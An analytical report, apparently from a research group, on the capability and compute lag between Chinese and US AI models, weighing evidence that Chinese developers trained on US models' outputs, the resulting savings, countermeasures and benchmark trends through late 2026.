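*p*_T and *p*_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token *v*, and the sum covers all tokens. The loss is lowest when the student also gives 60%, 30% and 10%.

In the common sense of the word, the student learns only from text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "sunny", the loss for that word is −ln *p*_S(sunny), and the student gets no direct information about the teacher's probabilities for "warm" or "wet". Over many completions of the same sentence, the average loss would approach the one in the formula above. A single completion carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so the student needs more text to learn as much.

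Companies that sell access to closed models do not provide the information needed for strict distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the US open model Olmo 3. The allegations against Chinese developers are therefore about training on text generated by US models, which is what "distillation" means from here on.

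Chinese researchers have openly described training models on the outputs of US models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

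A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers, write new training problems or clean up existing data. Lambert thinks most distillation is routine data processing of this kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

### Where the saving comes from

A developer saves few operations by having someone else's model write its training text. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10²² FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The saving in chip time is larger, because chips generate text inefficiently and developers discard much of it. Lambert's team used millions of chip-hours to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3, while the final training run of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 took an estimated 4.9 million.

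Most of the benefit comes from what the text contains. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between its successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If training on a few worked solutions from a stronger model raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%, and far fewer attempts are wasted.

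A company that is short of chips can also buy computing power by paying for access to a US model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing the result of one expensive query. A team can ask a US model a difficult question once, keep the answer if it is good, and use it in many training runs.

When a Chinese model is trained on the outputs of a US model, estimates of its training compute leave out the operations used to train the US model. This kind of training, called distillation, can therefore shorten the capability lag while leaving the compute lag unchanged.

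### Allegations and denials

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026. The memo described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of US laboratories, according to Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

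| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

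Later accusations involved larger numbers. Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. In September it disclosed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). That total probably includes the earlier Alibaba exchanges.

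In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that, for these companies, distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

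The agencies also objected to DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This objection is fair, but it does not affect the estimate of DeepSeek's training compute, which counts operations rather than dollars. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

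China rejects the allegations. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander". After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the claims as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting with US officials. A US official told Reuters that the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

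Outsiders cannot check the attributions, because they are based on account records that the US companies have not published. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. Still, several US companies and agencies have reported the same practice, and the Chinese papers confirm that some researchers use it.

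A model's own text is weaker evidence that it was trained on another model's outputs. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, and Lambert's *How distillation is used today* attributes this to training on Claude's answers. Analysts have also compared the words that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that one such comparison could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Text from all these models is now common on the web, so a model can pick up another's phrasing without deliberate distillation.

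Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models gained from them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What DeepSeek's own students show

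The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model as a teacher for smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. It trained them on 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch calls this strict distillation, but training on written examples is the common form of distillation, so the results are relevant to what an outsider could do with Claude or GPT.

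| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME, the school mathematics contest. Training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.02% of the compute Alibaba used to pretrain it. The smallest student's AIME score was less than half that of the 32-billion-parameter one. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

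The estimated compute saving from distillation depends heavily on the test. Epoch compared distilled models with ordinary ones and found that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems.

There are two good reasons to distrust the MATH figure. Qwen2.5 models had memorised many of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of that benchmark, before DeepSeek trained them. MATH scores are also close to the maximum, which hides differences between the students. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scores 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter student on MATH and 28 points lower on GPQA, but its odds of a correct answer are lower by the same factor, 3.2, on both tests.

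Science questions also depend more on knowledge, and 4 billion tokens of worked solutions cannot supply much of it. GPQA is therefore the better of the two benchmarks for judging the effect on a general-purpose model, though a single benchmark is a narrow basis for an estimate.

### The saving across many skills

Epoch looked for evidence on broader ability and found two imperfect examples. One was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and therefore with a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of the training recipe, so its effect alone was probably smaller than sixfold.

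The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model does much worse on some benchmarks. A Chinese company would probably gain less from distilling the same larger model, because OpenAI can use that model's output probabilities and as much of its text as it likes.

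From this, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a compute-poor developer needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for having a tenth as much as its competitors. In the earlier example of a tenfold compute gap, a threefold advantage in efficiency cut the capability lag from 10.4 months to 5.4.

The alleged campaigns were large enough to have an effect of this kind. The table compares them with open data sets and the set DeepSeek used for its student models. The sizes of the open sets come from RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* and, for Olmo 3, from Lambert. The last three rows assume Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

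| Data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 0.5 billion |
| R1's distillation set (2025) | 4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3's example answers (2025) | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot's alleged exchanges with Claude | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude | 130–325 billion |

Epoch used a rounder figure of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax, 25 times the size of R1's set. Lambert thinks data from the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. However, there may be much less new text than the table shows, because when a model works as an agent, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, and the same tokens are counted many times.

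DeepSeek's exchanges could contain almost as many tokens as R1's distillation set, but Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. Many of the exchanges were for grading answers or handling sensitive subjects, and he suspected only a small team was involved.

An estimate from inside DeepSeek is close to Epoch's. In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers put their lag at roughly three to six months and thought it could grow to nine without distillation, The News International reported. By that estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, which equals a two- to fourfold saving in compute if the leader's effective compute grows 14.4-fold a year, as in the earlier example. The agreement adds only a little support, because the DeepSeek figure is a secondhand report of an internal guess.

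Two practitioners think the effect is smaller. Lambert does not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' results and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a number of months. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that distillation helps but argues that Chinese developers would not lose much without it. Beren's company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, so Beren has both relevant experience and a stake in the question.

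US companies also train on synthetic text, often from their own stronger models. Lambert believes that one Claude Sonnet model overtook the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had trained it on the outputs of unfinished Opus models. The advantage Chinese companies have over US ones is therefore only part of what they save through distillation. It comes from using a teacher model better than any of their own without paying to develop it.

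That narrower advantage could still account for much of the difference in efficiency between DeepSeek and OpenAI. In the comparisons with GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, the difference is a factor of between just over one and five, the same range as the estimated saving. These comparisons cannot separate the contribution of US outputs from that of DeepSeek's own methods.

### Real skills and benchmark scores

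Distillation can shorten the real lag by making a Chinese model more capable, and benchmark results should reflect that. But if it raises benchmark scores by more than it improves performance on comparable new tasks, the measured lag will be shorter than the real one. Epoch thinks distilled models may be more prone to this because developers choose what to ask the teacher model and can pick questions that resemble popular benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall.

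The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity scores are a sign of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain few good examples of such work. A model trained on that data might match Claude in general coding but not in finding and exploiting software flaws. The British and US evaluators tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, so they measured a skill that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

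The idea is plausible, but other results do not fit it well. Claude Opus 4.8 has almost the same ECI as Kimi K3, and it scored 38% on ExploitBench in an earlier CAISI evaluation, only 6 points more than Kimi K3. So Kimi K3 is not unusually weak in cybersecurity compared with a US model of similar general ability, and the 44-point gap is to much stronger US models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also points the other way. According to The Next Web, the September advisory alleges that Z.ai had gathered billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. Kimi K3 was also far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, even though safeguards do not stop anyone from collecting math answers. A general weakness on very hard tasks would explain both results without distillation.

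Kimi K3's strengths match the allegations better. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot wanted Claude's abilities in agent tasks, coding and vision. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 five months later, 32 tested one of those abilities. But customers pay for these abilities, so Moonshot had reason to concentrate on them anyway.

Even if distillation produced these strengths, they seem to reflect real ability in a limited range of skills rather than artefacts of particular tests. Kimi K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking, which is based on people's votes, and Kimi K2.5 did no worse on the private half of MCP-Atlas than on the public half.

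That can still make the overall lag look too short on an index weighted towards coding and agent tasks, such as Artificial Analysis's. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Moonshot's launch announcement acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the best US models. This is consistent with a model that is better at benchmark tasks than in general use, but developers can produce such a model without distillation.

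Overfitting may make the measured lag one or two months too short. That estimate already includes any overfitting that comes from distillation, so a separate correction for distillation would count the same error twice.

### What a student still has to do for itself

A developer can distill only from models that already exist and that it can use. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and the September advisory lists Fable 5 among 18 US models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Export controls interrupted access for part of that time, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

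Lambert therefore thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot may well have collected some of Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models before the end of August. But after collecting outputs, developers still have to filter them, train on them and then put the model through further stages.

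The strongest model is not always the best teacher. According to Lambert, the developers of leading open data sets have found it very hard to update their methods to use stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better. Some teachers make the student worse. A Chinese developer might therefore lose less than expected if it had to train on the outputs of older or weaker models.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with another model's outputs. A model improves most by learning from its own attempts, because another model's answers don't show it which of its own mistakes to avoid. Lambert notes that most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating those attempts, so a developer cannot use Claude for this work. The developer could use Claude to grade the attempts, but Lambert considers this too expensive with a model like Fable 5, and the benefit too small.

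Beren describes distilled text as a "cold start" that gives reinforcement learning something to build on. The harder problems come afterwards and include creating varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and keeping the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek showed that the cold start is optional by training one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions, although this was less efficient and the model behaved somewhat oddly.

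Distillation should matter less as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks this is already happening, because training on example answers accounts for a smaller share of a model's final performance than it used to. Distillation remains most useful when a developer enters a field where US models are far ahead, and Lambert gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example.

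These limits help explain why distillation can keep a follower a few months behind the leaders without letting it catch up. A student model can outperform its teacher after enough further training, but a Chinese company would need its own compute for that. It also has no access to the models that US companies keep for internal use. If those companies delay releasing their best models, or release them only to selected customers, Chinese developers will be distilling older models.

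### Restrictions by late 2026

US companies have made their models harder to distil. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably for this reason, according to Lambert. In October 2026, Anthropic limited users' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The September advisory also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would make the answers less useful for training, but ordinary customers suspected by mistake could also get worse answers.

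These measures seem to have delayed at least one Chinese model. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, which would have been a delay of a month or two.

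A US rule that took effect on 19 November could delay GLM-5.5 further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to the same person. The rule restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, but this forecast concerns chips rather than distillation.

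In the meantime, Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 may have little effect on the measured lag.

Chinese developers could also find other sources of data. US companies pay specialists in fields such as mathematics and medicine to write out solutions, and Beren argues that China has plenty of people who could do the same. The main advantage of using a US model is that it is cheaper and quicker. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects a complete cut-off from US models to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups with their own data. On that view, Moonshot and Z.ai have more to lose than Alibaba or ByteDance.

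The evidence so far on the safeguards' effect is one delayed model and DeepSeek's internal forecast. The new limits on overseas computing power will make that effect harder to measure, because both measures slow the same companies at the same time. If Moonshot's next major model is late, a chip shortage will be at least as likely an explanation as the loss of US models' outputs.

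## Whether the two lags move together

The limits on distillation and overseas chips are too recent to show what keeps the capability lag short, but the record since 2023 offers another test. If training compute drives capability, Chinese models should fall further behind in capability after they fall further behind in compute. The compute lag has almost tripled since the end of 2024, but the capability lag has changed much less, and hardly at all since autumn 2025.

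### What each explanation predicts

When both countries use the same methods, the formula for effective compute makes the capability lag 41 to 59% of the compute lag. An extra year of compute lag should therefore add five to seven months to the capability lag. Some of that effect would come late, because a shortage of compute for experiments can hold back models that come out a year afterwards. The other explanations predict different patterns:

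| Explanation | What should happen to the capability lag |
|---|---|
| Training compute | It lengthens as the compute lag lengthens |
| Copied ideas | It stays close to the time needed to learn and apply a US method |
| Chinese engineering | It shortens only if Chinese methods improve faster than US ones |
| Distillation | It shortens as developers collect more US outputs, and lengthens after a crackdown |
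| Overfitting | It shortens on public benchmarks but not on private ones |
| Release timing | It shortens while US companies hold models back, and lengthens once they release them |

### The two series since 2023

In the table below, the compute lag is counted from the date a US model first used more training compute than the largest known Chinese training run. The capability figures are averages for each period, calculated by applying Epoch AI's day-by-day rule to the scores it published in September 2026. The compute ratio compares the training compute of the most capable US and Chinese models for which Epoch has estimates.

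| Period | Compute lag at end of period | Compute ratio | Average capability lag | Average ECI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | At least 9 months | Missing | 7.6 months | 12.9 points |
| 2024 | 13 months | 12 | 7.2 months | 7.4 points |
| 2025 | 25 months | 16 | 4.1 months | 5.5 points |
| January to August 2026 | 33 months | Missing | 6.0 months | 8.2 points |
| September to 5 December 2026 | 36 months | Missing | Missing | Missing |

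The 2023 compute lag is a minimum because GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and Epoch AI lists no Chinese model above that level before January 2024. The two ratios compare o1 with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The compute estimates for o1 and GPT-5 are speculative. The ratios are also hard to extend to later models, because Epoch's comparison of the two countries gives no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, the US models that led at the end of 2025.

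Between 2024 and 2025, the compute lag nearly doubled, while the average capability lag fell by three months. Much of that fall occurred because Chinese developers took a long time to match GPT-4, which raised the 2024 average. The capability lag averaged 12 months from the start of 2024 until Qwen2-72B came out on 7 June, and 3.4 months for the rest of the year. The 12-month figure may be too high, since the ECI data omit GLM-4 and Doubao-pro.

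If the series starts in June 2024 instead, the average capability lag rises from 3.4 months to 4.1 in 2025 and 6.0 in 2026. Without the one-point tolerance in Epoch's rule, the average still rises from 4.9 months in 2025 to 6.3 in 2026.

An increase of one and a half to two months in the capability lag is far less than the largest known training runs imply. The compute lag measured from those runs should have added four to six months over the ten months between the midpoints of the last two periods. Epoch's January 2025 trend lines fit better. If both trends continued, the compute lag grew by only about four months a year, which would add 1.3 to 1.9 months to the capability lag over the same ten months.

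The timing fits less well, though. The table gives the lag on release day for every Chinese model that has set a national ECI record since January 2025:

| Chinese models | Release dates | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | January to July 2025 | 1.1 to 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 | September to December 2025 | 4.9 to 5.7 months |
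| Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi K3 | January to July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.7 months |

The capability lag grew during 2025, as US labs moved on from the reasoning models that DeepSeek had matched quickly. It then stayed at about five months in 2026, even though a slowly widening compute gap should have kept lengthening it.

One possible reason is that the gap in compute between the best models has not grown much. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the capability gap had stayed steady because the overall compute gap had stayed about the same. It saw some growth in the training-compute gap, but not dramatic growth. If the ratio of US to Chinese training compute rose from 12 to 16, the capability lag would lengthen by only about a ninth, which is too little to detect. The ratio would still be 16 in 2026 if Claude Fable 5 took 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP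 to train, somewhat less than Grok 3, and Kimi K3 took the middle estimate of 1.9 × 10²⁵. Anthropic has not published Claude Fable 5's training compute, which would be needed to check this.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

The average lag was more than a month shorter in 2026 than in 2024, but the average gap in ECI points was larger. The US frontier was moving faster in 2026, so each month of lag corresponded to more points.

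A six-month lag was a gap of 3 points at the old pace of 6 points a year, but it is a gap of 7 points at the pace since September 2024, 14 points a year. At the rate found for the Llama models, about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a 3-point gap is equivalent to twice as much training compute and a 7-point gap to six times as much.

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly six months later. When the leader speeds up, the follower continues at the slower rate for another six months, so the gap in points widens until the follower speeds up too. The lag in time stays at six months throughout.

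The gap can also keep growing when both improve at the same rate. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, if the leader can handle ten-hour tasks, a follower six months behind can handle tasks of about three and a half hours. A year later, the leader could handle 80-hour tasks and the follower 28-hour tasks. The leader's tasks are 2.8 times as long in both cases, but the difference has grown from 6.5 hours to 52.

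A lag in months is still the right measure of how long Chinese models take to match a US capability. The gap in points is better for judging how much more the leader can do at a given moment.

### Claims that the gap is narrowing

The best evidence for narrowing comes from cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute found that the lag of leading open models was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older.

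The lag was greater on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later completed once. Sonnet 4.5 was released seven months before DeepSeek-V4-Pro and was not at the frontier in cybersecurity even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

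The comparison also shows that the lag can shorten while the gap in capability widens. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched US models from November and February. Between February and June, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen. The institute warned that its result applies only to cybersecurity and does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

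An earlier estimate from the institute suggests less change. According to techUK, the institute said in its December 2025 report on AI in general that open models were 4 to 8 months behind and that the gap was narrowing. That range is only slightly wider than the 4 to 7 months found for cybersecurity the following summer.

In July 2026, Nathan Lambert's essay *Kimi K3* argued that Moonshot's model had cut the gap from a "debated 6-9 months" to perhaps 3 to 5. He based this on the model's high rankings, including second place on an index from Vals AI, and did not calculate a lag. On the ECI, Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months, which is within his new range, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus had trailed by the same amount when it was released in March. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between the two countries from 8.9 points to 5.2, but its lag in months was typical of models that set a new Chinese record.

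Stanford's AI Index suggests that most of the narrowing in capability happened earlier. Its comparison of Arena scores shows the US lead shrinking from May 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Futurism quotes its finding that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top US model in February 2025, and that the gap then fluctuated in single digits until March 2026. The ECI also shows the gap narrowing up to early 2025, although it puts R1 about 3 points behind o1.

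On the ECI, the longest lag since 2023 was about 15 months, and every Chinese record holder since July 2025 has trailed by at least four months on release day. These figures make it harder to support the stronger claim of Zhang Yaqin, of Tsinghua University, who told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind.

The same article says DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduced Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap to about 3%, the lowest on record, but that some Qwen, GLM and Kimi models score higher than DeepSeek's on the Artificial Analysis index. The record is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models are catching up in general.

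The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute as saying that China is generally considered about seven months behind. His figure reflects a common view rather than a new measurement.

### Claims that the gap is widening

CAISI wrote only that the US "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which suggests a fairly steady lead, but some people take its trend lines as evidence that the countries are diverging. In a personal blog post, *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 describes what appears to be the same chart and says the two lines have similar slopes.

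US and Chinese capability scores may be diverging slightly. The blog puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 150 on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 800 fifteen months later, so China gained about 43 points a month. The US gained about 54 a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, if GPT-5 also scored about 800. But these rates cover different periods, and R1's score is only read from a chart. At China's rate, closing the 460-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 would take almost 11 months.

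Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu warned, "The truth may be that the gap [...] is actually widening." When Epoch AI quoted him in April 2026, the evidence supported him. The gap between the best US and Chinese ECI scores had grown from about 3 points in late July 2025 to more than 10 by the end of March 2026, just before Qwen 3.6 Plus came out. The lag on release day stayed at about five months, so Tang could be right about capability even if Chinese developers were taking no longer to match a given US model.

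Epoch's comparison of open and closed models also found that the lag had widened slightly, from the three-month average reported in October 2025 to four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The extra month is within the uncertainty of most individual lags.

The most pessimistic figure is a forecast. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, domestic chip technology that is still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation. DeepSeek's researchers had given the same figure in October for a future without distillation. Ahmed's forecast concerns what might happen under the new restrictions, so measurements from before the autumn cannot confirm or refute it.

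### Standings after August 2026

Kimi K3 was not alone for long. Alibaba and DeepSeek released models with similar scores within a month:

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model more than a point above it | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.8 months |
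| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 months |

DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 6 points higher than the April preview. Even so, its lag was hardly shorter than the preview's six and a half months, because the best US models had also improved.

US companies then pulled further ahead in points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. If Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model, the gap had returned to almost 9 points, as large as before that model's release. The comparison is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose by about a point between the two sets of data. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology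 to use a Bayesian model*.

Kimi K3 also slipped on the Artificial Analysis index. It was third in July but ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Scores for a newer version of the index, collected by the newsletter archive The Code, show the gap at the top:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 |
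|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 36 |

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5. On version 4.3, Kimi K3 is six points behind. Among other changes, the new version replaced a customer-service test with 657 business tasks from a private set. A private test should widen the gap if Chinese developers had overfitted to the old one, but the new tasks may also just be harder for Kimi K3.

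Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the newest US models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the ECI. No Chinese model released since mid-August seems to have a published ECI score, so the current lag cannot be calculated directly. If no newer Chinese model had improved on the scores above, the lag on 5 December would be nine months on the ECI, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, and at least six months on the Artificial Analysis index, because Fable 5 scored well above 44 when it came out in June.

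The true lags are probably shorter, because Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have all released new flagships since then. At the pace scaling01 estimated for Moonshot, its best model would have scored about 163 by early December, roughly level with the US model Fable 5. That would put Moonshot six months behind, counting from Fable 5.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a difficult new test in which AI agents do tax work, shows a wide gap between US and Chinese models. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, while the best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6% and Kimi K3 passed none. Because every model scored so close to zero, the results cannot show which older US model Kimi K3 resembles, so they give little indication of the lag in months.

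### Which explanations the record favours

If the size of the largest training run alone determined capability, Chinese models would have been 13 to 19 months behind US models in capability by August 2026. They were about six months behind, which is evidence against this simplest version of the compute explanation.

The two lags may still be linked more weakly. Chinese developers may need to keep within some distance of US compute to stay five months behind in capability, and Moonshot's large increase in compute between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 is consistent with this. Lambert adds that Chinese companies have had fewer users to serve, which left them more of their compute for training. The gap in R&D compute could therefore have stayed steady even as the gap grew in known final training runs or in total compute budgets.

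Copying fits the steady five-month lag best. A follower that learns from each US release and then needs a few months to train its own model would stay about that far behind, even as the frontier sped up. Copying also fits the brief drop in the lag to about one month in early 2025, when reasoning training was easy to reproduce. But the capability series doesn't show whether Chinese developers copied methods or distilled US models, because both begin with a US release.

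Distillation alone fits the evidence less well. Anthropic's count of suspected distillation exchanges rose from 16 million in February 2026 to nearly 200 million in September, but the capability lag did not clearly shorten. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, and distillation may have offset a growing shortage of compute. Distillation may therefore help keep the lag from growing, but there is no sign that more distillation shortens it.

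Overfitting cannot explain all the reported narrowing either, since the UK institute found a shorter lag on tests it built itself. Release timing explains some of the movement in the autumn, when several US releases pushed Kimi K3 down the rankings within two months.

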